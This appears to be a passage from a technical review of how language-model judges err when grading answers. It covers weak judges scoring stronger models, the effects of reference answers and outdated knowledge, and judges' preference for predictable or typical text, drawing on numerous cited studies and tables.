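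Developers may not need to retrain a judge from scratch each time a better model appears. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on weak models' answers and trained them further on strong models' answers. This reduced the drop from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points, though they tried only one training method.

We can't tell from these numbers why the judges made mistakes. A judge that chooses the wrong answer in a pair also rejects the right one, but it may have done so because the right answer seemed strange or because the wrong one seemed convincing. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' mistakes are much harder to catch, so the second explanation probably accounts for more of the drop. If so, retraining may help mainly by teaching judges to notice subtler mistakes.

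Singh and colleagues gave both groups of generators the same questions, so question difficulty did not differ between the groups. But they included a question only if at least one weak generator had given both right and wrong answers to it in 20 attempts, which again excluded problems that only strong models could solve.

### What newer models have shown

Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict and, in mathematics, with the much larger Qwen3-235B. The judges still accepted a smaller share of correct answers (TPR) on harder problems, and still rejected a smaller share of wrong answers (TNR) as generators got stronger. Long reasoning helped the judges catch more errors on easier problems.

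*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers newer pairs of models in several debate-style formats. False acceptances made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 conditions. The most relevant exception was Qwen3.5-35B judged by the much smaller Qwen3-4B, where false rejections and false acceptances were about equally common.

A judge that wrongly rejects as many answers as it wrongly accepts can still be much too lenient. If a generator gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and the judge makes 10 errors of each kind, the judge rejects 12.5% of the correct answers and accepts 50% of the wrong ones.

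Small judges can be fairly accurate when they have a reference answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters, and the best gave the right verdict about 90% of the time. The top judges scored 92 to 97% on mathematics but only 76 to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. These figures combine wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, so they do not show how many correct answers the judges rejected.

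The newer judges that reject too many correct answers are often the stronger ones. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the judges first saw only an answer and then the reasoning behind it. On grade-school mathematics, the strong judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly changed its verdict to "incorrect" on 14% of the samples. The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, tended to accept nearly everything. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was similarly strict and rejected many valid proofs.

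*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers judges that use screenshots to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone. The study examined cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT models, 30 of the 48 cases were false rejections, while with Qwen models, 71 of 78 were false acceptances. One cause of the GPT judges' false rejections was an "unfamiliar success state", meaning that the judge did not recognize a successful result as success.

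Some judges reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2% of wrong ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been unusually easy to catch.

Programs written by models can be even stricter. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model that wrote them, these programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. A program can only test for success as the model defined it, so it may reject a valid solution that the model did not anticipate. Here, too, leading models produced false rejections, as weaker ones did.

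These results show that the balance of errors depends heavily on the judge, the task and the format. But they do not repeat Zhou and colleagues' comparison, which varied the generator's strength while keeping the problems fixed. It is therefore still uncertain how the generator's strength affects false rejections for the leading models of late 2026.

### An experiment that would settle the question

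The missing test would use problems that a strong model solves and the judge does not. Weak models give no correct answers to such problems, so the experimenter would have to create the comparison:

1. Collect hard problems with answers that experts or a proof checker can confirm. Have the judge attempt each one several times, and keep those it usually gets wrong. Add a set of problems that it usually gets right.
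2. Take a correct solution by the strong model. Give it to a weaker model, ideally one that writes like the judge, and ask for the same argument in its own words.
3. Have experts confirm that both versions are correct, complete and similar in length and detail. Measure the perplexity of each version for the judge, to check that the rewritten one really is more familiar as text.
4. Show the judge one version at a time, without naming the author or giving a reference answer, and ask whether it is correct.
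5. Do the same with wrong solutions by the strong model, keeping the original mistake in both versions.

The first step matters because a model's general strength doesn't reliably predict what it can judge. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a cheap judge solved one programming task in all three attempts, while a frontier judge solved it in one of three. The frontier judge praised the bug that its own solutions tended to contain. Running these checks on four tasks cost about 3 pence with the cheap judge and 15 pence with the frontier one.

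Researchers need to match the answers' level of detail because detail alone can affect verdicts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that some judges rejected more correct work, by 21 percentage points overall, when they saw more detailed records of how the work was done. They still caught nearly all the errors. If strong models explain their work in more detail, researchers who don't control for this could mistake a reaction to detail for a reaction to unfamiliar ideas.

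The wrong solutions show whether the judge is stricter with unfamiliar text overall or only worse at recognizing when such text is correct. They should contain the strong model's real mistakes, because a judge that is good at catching artificial errors can still miss the ones a strong model tends to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) makes this argument about testing verifiers in general.

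The experiment would not have to be very large, because it would compare two versions of the solution to each problem. Suppose the judge accepts only the familiar version on 20% of the problems and only the original on 10%, and gives both the same verdict on the rest. About 235 problems would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. It would take the most work to find that many problems the judge cannot solve and to get experts to check both solutions to each.

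If the judge accepted the rewritten solutions more often than the originals, it would be penalizing the strong model's writing style. If it rejected both versions equally often, and mainly on problems it could not solve, the cause would be the judge's own errors on those problems, and more familiar wording would not help. If it accepted nearly all the correct solutions and still rejected most of the wrong ones, it would be able to check solutions to problems it could not solve itself.

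## What does a judge do when it would have given a different answer?

A judge with its own answer to a question tends to reject different answers, and some judges do so even when the reference answer contradicts their own. A judge that can't answer the question usually accepts whatever reads well, but it can reject most of a correct answer if told to look for errors. Correct reference answers prevent many of these mistakes, mainly on questions with only one right answer.

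### How disagreement becomes rejection

A judge without a reference answer may go through these steps:

1. It works out its own answer to the question.
2. It finds the final answer in the generator's response.
3. It compares the two.
4. If they differ, it concludes that the generator made a mistake.

The last step is the unreliable one, because a difference only shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

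For example, a company leases telephones for two years from April 1, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. What is its lease expense for the year ending December 31? The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, and nine months of it fall in this accounting year, so the answer is $7,875. If the judge overlooks the April start and gets $10,500, it will mark $7,875 wrong and accept $10,500 from any generator that made the same mistake.

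*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without a reference in this way. Suppose the judge solves a share a of the questions, whether or not the generator does. Each question has k possible answers, the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, and it accepts only answers that match its own. Then

TPR = a, and the share of wrong answers it accepts = (1 − a)/(k − 1).

With four options and a = 40%, the judge accepts 40% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. With free-text answers, k is very large, so the judge accepts almost no wrong answers but still only 40% of correct ones. Under this model, judges with little knowledge of a subject should be extremely strict about open-ended answers. Many real judges are too lenient, so they must often be doing something other than comparing answers. Even when GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, Zhou and colleagues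 found a mistake in its own solution only 39.1% of the time.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

If a judge relies on its own answer only because it has nothing better, giving it a reference answer should stop it from doing so. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving judges false references. For questions from four datasets, the study paired each true reference with a false one and produced two candidate answers, one matching each reference. Thirteen judges graded both candidates against each reference. Their task was to grade against the reference, so a verdict counted as right if it followed the reference, even a false one.

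In a "random swap", the replacement came from another question with the same type of answer, so it could be absurd. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six of the judges lost on science questions (SciQ) and general-knowledge questions (NQ-Open) when the false reference replaced the true one.

| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible |
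|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 27.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 33.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Most of GPT-4o's errors were rejections. With random swaps on SciQ, it accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the reference. In one case the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate answer were "Bing Russell". The judge noted that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the candidate wrong. The small reasoning model Qwen-3-4B-think made the opposite error. It accepted 93% of the matching answers, but also 76% of the true answers that the reference contradicted.

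In most settings, it's fine for a judge to reject Bing Russell, so the random swaps exaggerate the practical problem. The plausible swaps are closer to what happens when a correct reference conflicts with a judge's mistaken belief. On those swaps, GPT-4o accepted 60 to 80% of the answers that matched the reference, depending on the dataset, while the ten open models accepted at least 82% and usually well over 90%.

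Two further tests indicate that the judges' beliefs caused the errors. When the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer, the judges lost almost no accuracy, so they could follow the instructions. Accuracy also fell more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, possibly because the judges knew enough about famous people to be sure they were the wrong answer.

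Larger models were not reliably better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30.4 points of accuracy and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 23.7. GPT-5 lost almost none, so newer frontier judges may not have this problem, but this report is about weaker judges.

Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only partly. Telling it to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced the loss on SciQ random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Showing it examples of swapped references left the loss about the same, at 49.2. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2, and taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts gave 65.4. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had used its own knowledge to override the reference. But reasoning helped with plausible swaps, reducing the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points on SciQ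 and from 10.9 to 2.3 on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

References are much more useful when they are correct and the judge doesn't know the answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, including the telephone lease above, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts labeled the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, with three annotations for each. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

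Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions a judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how well judges agreed with the experts when choosing between a right and a wrong answer, measured by Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge saw either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or a human-written reference.

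| Judge | Solved: none | Solved: own | Solved: human | Failed: none | Failed: own | Failed: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

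Without a reference answer, every judge graded much worse on questions it had answered incorrectly itself. Those questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons, such as longer or more confusing answers. But GPT-4o's agreement on them rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it was given a human reference, so most of its difficulty came from not knowing the correct answer.

A weaker judge with good references can therefore beat a stronger one without them. When grading one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a κ of 0.54 on the questions it had solved and 0.56 on those it had failed. GPT-4o without references had 0.46 and 0.16. GPT-4o was better at answering the finance questions, solving 68% to Qwen's 46%.

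These agreement figures don't show whether the judges mostly rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones.

### Why ignorance makes some judges lenient and others harsh

Most studies find that judges without references are too lenient. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore's AICET, reports that judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when judges give ratings instead of verdicts, the scores bunch near the top of the scale because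 most answers look good on their own.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found the opposite in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They tested three judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, on answers that AI systems had written from retrieved passages and in which human annotators had marked the errors. Without the passages, the judges flagged 73 to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong. They still flagged 25 to 57% when they could see the passages, so missing information was not the only cause.

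The task and the scoring probably explain much of the difference. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a list of error types and asked it to quote the offending text, which encourages it to find something to flag. A judge that only has to answer "correct" or "incorrect" can accept an answer without checking each detail. Kumar and colleagues also measured the share of text flagged, whereas most other studies count verdicts on whole answers.

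The rule for combining repeated runs also adds false alarms, because on free-text tasks an error counted if any of three runs reported it. Suppose each run wrongly flags a correct sentence 40% of the time, independently of the others. This rule would then flag 78% of correct sentences, while a majority vote would flag 35%.

Pooling cannot be the whole explanation, though. On a set of claims with majority votes, a judge without the source document called 43% of supported claims unsupported, compared with 15% when it had the document. A judge asked whether a claim is supported has reason to say no when it sees nothing to support it, while a judge asked whether an answer is correct can rely on how plausible the answer sounds.

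The judge's verdict also depends on what the answer says. One system replied that its passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs, but it flagged the reply once it saw the passages. A cautious reply like this gives the judge no names or figures to doubt, unlike a detailed correct answer, which contains many that the judge cannot confirm.

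Whether the judge forms its own answer may matter most for unfamiliar answers. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. With the relevant background knowledge, it flagged 15%. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to recall the answer it believed and use that as a reference. This is how rejection by disagreement works, but the prompts were also worded differently, so the question may not be the only cause.

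### When the judge's knowledge is out of date

A judge model mostly lacks information about events after its training data ends. If a country elects a new president after that, a judge without a reference or a search tool may reject the new name because its training data has the old one. Stronger generators are often newer, so their training data may include facts that changed after the judge's training data ended.

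The best evidence comes from FreshQA, one of the four datasets Lee and colleagues used, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change. False references reduced judges' accuracy only a little on fast-changing facts, and more on facts that never change. Judges seem to hold weaker beliefs about things that change often, and so follow the reference more readily. If so, outdated knowledge is most likely to cause false rejections when a fact was stable for years and then changed. The experiment did not test this directly, because its references were false rather than newly true.

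Outdated knowledge can also make a judge lenient. In Davidson and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, models that had learned a changed fact still accepted the old version. References can also be outdated, and a judge that follows an old answer key will reject a correct new answer even if its own knowledge is current.

### What reference answers fix, and what they break

References help most when a question has one correct answer. On JudgeBench, judges pick the correct answer from a pair, using difficult questions from existing datasets. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that Kev-4B, a small model that makes quick decisions, scored 88.0% on JudgeBench with a reference, 6.7 points below Claude Opus. Eleven of the study's 14 quick-decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% with a reference, statistically tied with Opus. References also reduce shared mistakes. In *JuryProbe*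 (2026), panels of three judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 corrupted claims without references and none with them.

A reference can make a judge less accurate when many answers are acceptable. On a test of following precise instructions, the reference-guided judge in *To Jev or Not to Jev* was right 28% of the time, compared with 50% when it used a checklist. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a news article and asked it to find errors in a summary. It flagged 31% of the correct sentences as errors, and 70% when they also gave it a good human-written summary as a reference. An accurate summary can mention things that the reference leaves out.

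A judge given a reference answer may also penalize a correct answer because the reference leaves it out. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges with references made 66 errors by being too strict and only 5 by being too lenient, over 624 answers. Most of the strict errors happened where the references were incomplete. For 26 answers that the reference-based labels counted as wrong but human annotators judged correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave averages of 0.65 to 0.78.

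*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar imbalance with official answers to legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8% of all cases) and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones (0.9% of all cases). Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official answer.

Giving judges reference answers doesn't always make them stricter. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about solar-cell materials. When given the reference answers, the judge Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of correct ones. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct, but the judge's errors raised the reported accuracy to 32.5%.

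The reference also has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had wrong answers or invalid reasoning. They also edited correct references to make the final answer wrong while keeping the style the same. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with the correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. The edited references caused many false rejections, while reference answers to unrelated questions did not.

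*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) shows the same effect for the values that AI agents enter when they use software tools. The researchers changed the correct value in a reference to a wrong one and left the rest of the text alone. On two benchmarks, the share of correct values that four judges accepted then fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and the share of wrong values they accepted rose by 20 to 58 points.

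These judges deferred to false references, while those in Lee and colleagues' random-swap tests often overruled them. The difference probably depends on how believable the reference is and how sure the judge is of its own answer. A judge can easily tell that Bing Russell is not Mowgli's enemy, but it may be unsure about a lease expense or a value in a long record of software use, so it is likely to miss reference errors of that kind.

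### Should the judge answer the question first?

Asking the judge to solve the question before grading makes it explicitly compare its own answer with the one it is grading. This may help a judge that would otherwise accept any fluent answer, because a wrong answer will usually differ from the judge's own correct one. But when the judge's own answer is wrong, the comparison can lead it to reject a correct answer.

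The results from Krumdick and colleagues fit this. In the pairwise test, every judge did better with its own answer as the reference on questions it had solved. Yi 1.5 34B gained the most, from 0.31 to 0.53. On questions they had failed, none of the five judges did better with their own answers, and GPT-4o fell from 0.30 to 0.16. When judges graded one answer at a time, the effects were small and went in both directions.

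Kumar and colleagues' test also suggests caution. Showing the judge the question more than doubled its false alarms on correct answers, and may have worked like a mild version of having it answer first.

Answering first is therefore reasonable when the judge can solve most of the questions, but risky when a stronger model solves many that the judge cannot. Developers could limit the risk by having an expert check the judge's answers before using them as references. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges using the model's checked answers had an average agreement of 0.61 with the experts, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with no reference. The expert doesn't have to write a solution when the judge's answer is correct, but someone still has to supply one when it is wrong.

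## Do judges prefer text they find predictable?

Judges tend to score text higher when they find it predictable, and some favor such text more than people do. This alone doesn't show that they penalize correct but unfamiliar answers, because predictable text is often also clearer or more accurate, and most of the studies don't control for correctness. In the one experiment that measures perplexity on questions with known answers, perplexity explains only a small part of a judge's preferences.

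### How to measure predictability

Researchers call a token's negative log probability its surprise, which is low when the model expected the token. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprise over the answer's T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p(token | question and earlier tokens)).

Suppose a user asks for the name of a mammal, and each word of the answer is one token.

| Answer | Correct? | Token probabilities | Average surprise | Perplexity |
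|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brown bear | Yes | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1.39 | 4 |
| The brown snake | No | 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 | 1.62 | 5 |
| The brown hyena | Yes | 1/2, 1/4, 1/64 | 2.08 | 8 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is calculated from a particular model's predictions, so a text that is predictable to one judge may not be to another. It also reflects the average surprise over all tokens, which can hide an unusual idea. If a 200-token solution contains one token that the model gave a probability of 1 in 1,000, that token adds only about 0.03 nats to the average. A proof with a new key step may therefore have low perplexity if the rest is ordinary mathematical prose.

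A text's measured predictability also depends on what comes before it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that a one-word story, "Silence", had an average surprise of 6.2 (a perplexity of almost 500) when they scored it alone. The first words of any text are hard to predict without context, and a short text has few later words to bring the average down. Nik Khah and Bahreini fixed this by putting the writing prompt before every story.

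### Likelihood as the score

One way to judge answers with a language model is to score each answer by the likelihood the model assigns it, instead of asking the model for a verdict. A less likely answer then scores lower, even if it is correct. In the example, the wrong "brown snake" would score higher than the correct "brown hyena".

A prompted judge reads the whole answer and then outputs a verdict, such as "correct" or "A". The model still calculates a probability for each word of the answer, but the verdict is chosen from the probabilities it gives the possible verdicts. It might give "hyena" a probability of 1/64 as the next word in an answer, then give "correct" a probability of 99% after reading the whole answer. Its verdicts may still correlate with perplexity, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

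*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared perplexity with prompted judges on eight datasets with human ratings. For criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. Its advantage was largest for readability, where it reached 0.73 and prompted judges reached 0.34 or less. Perplexity was a poor measure of reasoning. On step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems, its correlation was only 0.16, while prompted judges with a full scoring guide reached 0.39.

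Weak judges were still unreliable when asked for a verdict. GPT-4's scores for the logical correctness of answers had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B's. The models other than GPT-4 gave mostly high scores, even to illogical answers.

### Do judges favor predictable text more than people do?

Predictable answers may deserve their higher scores, so researchers have compared judges' ratings with human ratings of the same texts. If a judge favors predictable text more than people do, they count the difference as bias.

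Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared scores with perplexity (lower means more predictable) for 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. The summaries that GPT-4 gave 5 out of 5 for coherence had a mean perplexity of 5.3, and those it gave 2 had 8.2. For human experts the figures were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.8. GPT-4 also tended to give lower scores when the original article was less predictable, but the experts did not. The perplexities came from a GPT-3 model, so GPT-4's own may have been different.

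The best-known version of the claim comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which first appeared in 2024. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The analysis had three steps:

1. Calculate the judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair, and take the difference.
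2. Group the pairs with similar differences.
3. In each group, compare how often the judge and the users preferred the first answer.

Four of the six judges favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than the users did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models added later. Those four judges' preference was about equally strong whether they or another model had written the answer. Predictability may therefore cause judges to prefer their own answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), adjusting for likelihood removed 61% of judges' extra support for models from their own family, but whether predictability causes these preferences remains unresolved.

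Wataoka and colleagues left GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 out of this analysis because they could not obtain perplexities for them. They also did not hold correctness fixed, which is a larger problem because users can vote for wrong answers. Suppose a judge has learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra. It will assign "Canberra" a lower perplexity than "Sydney", and it should prefer "Canberra". If some users voted for "Sydney", the judge's correct choice would look like a bias towards predictable text.

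### Correct answers in a less familiar language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Fairness or Fluency?* by using questions with known answers. They took multiple-choice questions from MMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU into 14 languages, and asked seven judges to choose between the correct option and a wrong one. In some tests, for example, the correct option was in Chinese and the wrong one in English, and in others the languages were reversed. The researchers told the judges to ignore the language.

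A judge favors English if it is right more often when the correct answer is in English than when it is in the other language. Most judges favored English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favored the English answer, but M-Prometheus-14B almost always favored the answer in the question's language.

To test whether perplexity explained the preference, Zhou, Luo and colleagues first controlled for phrasing. They asked the judge the question, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite both options in the style of the judge's reply. They calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer.

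The correlation between the perplexity difference and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone could account for 9 to 16% of the variation in preferences (the correlation squared). A language bias also remained after accounting for perplexity. For the same perplexity difference, M-Prometheus was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Language explained the most beyond perplexity for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

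The automatic rewriting may have introduced noise, which would make perplexity look less important than it is. But the observed correlation need not come from a preference for predictable wording. In the test with a correct Chinese answer, the English answer was always wrong, so the judge's beliefs can explain why its preference varied from question to question, while differences in correctness cannot. When both answers are phrased the same way, the more probable one is mostly the one the judge believes is correct. A judge that chooses it may be rejecting the other answer because it disagrees with it, as in the experiments with reference answers.

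Judges probably reject some correct answers simply because they understand too little of them. This may be why some judges did little better than chance when both answers were in Yoruba or Swahili.

### Does training give judges a taste for predictable text?

Post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, tends to make the model's own writing more predictable. It might also teach the model to reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

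Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They used each family's base model, which has had no post-training, and its versions after two further training stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

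The judge was asked which story in each pair was better. The middle column below shows how much less surprising each version's stories were than the base model's, as measured by the other family's base model. The last column shows how much the judge's chance of picking a story rose if it was the more predictable one in an average pair, with length held fixed.

| Model | Change in its stories' average surprise | Its lean towards predictable stories as a judge |
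|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | +2.3 points |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | +1.9 points |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | +2.6 points |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | +2.8 points |
| Zephyr base | – | −0.8 points |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | −0.8 points |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | −2.5 points |

The writing became more predictable in both model families, but the judges' preferences barely changed. OLMo-2's preference for more predictable stories grew by half a point, while Zephyr's judges shifted slightly towards the less predictable ones.

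Ten prompts are too few for precise estimates, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how large a change the experiment could have missed. Their 95% upper bound on any increase in OLMo-2's lean toward predictable stories is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differ most. The lean could therefore have doubled undetected, but a strong new preference for predictable stories is unlikely.

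The direction of the lean is harder to interpret. Each pair compared stories from two training stages, and stories from later stages are more predictable. A judge that preferred the later stories for another reason, such as their polish, would therefore appear to prefer predictable ones. When the researchers adjusted for training stage, the lean of OLMo-2's DPO and final judges reversed. They therefore make no claim about direction and report only that they did not detect the change they were looking for.

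A cleaner test needs two stories by the same writer that are equally good but not equally predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make such pairs with Zephyr in three ways:

- They told the model to write a story that it would give a probability below 10%. The stories did not become less predictable.
- They raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random. The stories became much less predictable, but at least one contradicted itself.
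- They picked the more and less predictable of the model's ordinary stories. The difference was real but smaller, and two of the four less predictable stories they read had serious breaks in logic.

The two researchers then read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and in six of them preferred the more predictable story. A judge with the same preferences might be right, so they did not run any judges on these pairs.

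Training can also push a judge to prefer less predictable text. When asked which text was more creative, Zephyr's SFT version chose a story with its words in random order over the original 87% of the time.

### Human raters and typicality bias

People also favor familiar text, and this matters for model judges because reward models learn from people's preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the tendency typicality bias. They connect it with findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe what is easy to read. Their model of a rating is

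reward = true quality + α × log probability of the answer + noise,

where the probability comes from a base model. If α is above zero, the more probable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the answer that was more probable under a base model had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Under the standard model of preferences, an α of 0.57 means that raters choosing between two answers of equal true quality would prefer the more probable one 64% of the time if its average log probability per token were one unit higher.

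This comes closest to comparing equally correct answers. But helpfulness covers more than correctness, so the more probable answer may also have been clearer or more complete. In that case, α measures some real quality as well as bias.

Zhang and colleagues then derive what such ratings do to a model in training:

1. Training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of β times its distance from the base model.
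2. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to (base probability) × exp(reward/β).
3. With the biased reward inserted, this becomes (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

The exponent 1 + α/β is above 1, so answers that were already likely become more likely at the expense of equally good but rarer ones. With an exponent of 2, two equally good answers with base probabilities of 80% and 20% end up at 94% and 6%. This happens even if the reward model reproduces people's ratings perfectly, because the ratings themselves are biased.

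How much the bias narrows output in practice is less clear. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token, but the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer, so their estimates cannot be used directly in the exponent. Preference ratings are also not the only cause of predictable writing. In both model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini followed, nearly all the drop in surprise came with SFT, before any training on ranked pairs, although the example answers used in SFT may themselves reflect people's preferences. But SFT can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

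The model can still produce the rarer answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with its probability, the models' creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they were asked for one answer at a time. Diversity increased more in larger models, which may partly explain why a similar request failed with the small Zephyr model.

### Typical but wrong against unusual but right

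A harder test of a judge is to make the familiar answer the wrong one. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) does this for systems that score how well an image fits a written prompt. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong image shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

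The benchmark has 45,400 such image pairs, covering animals, objects and people. For people, "typical" means fitting a social stereotype. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the correct image in a sample that humans also judged.

| Evaluator | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 52% | 48% | 62% |
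| CLIPScore, which measures the similarity of image and text | 25% | 28% | 32% |

CLIPScore did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have favored the typical image. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret, because a judge that overlooked the branch and had no preference for cats would also score about 50%. Ties also counted as failures, and a judge that rates images one at a time may often give both the same rating.

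In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) describe a similar weakness in judges of text, which they call familiar knowledge bias. Judges with this bias prefer answers that repeat well-known facts or sayings over answers that do what the user asked. For example, if a user wants a new ending for an old proverb, the judge may prefer the original ending.

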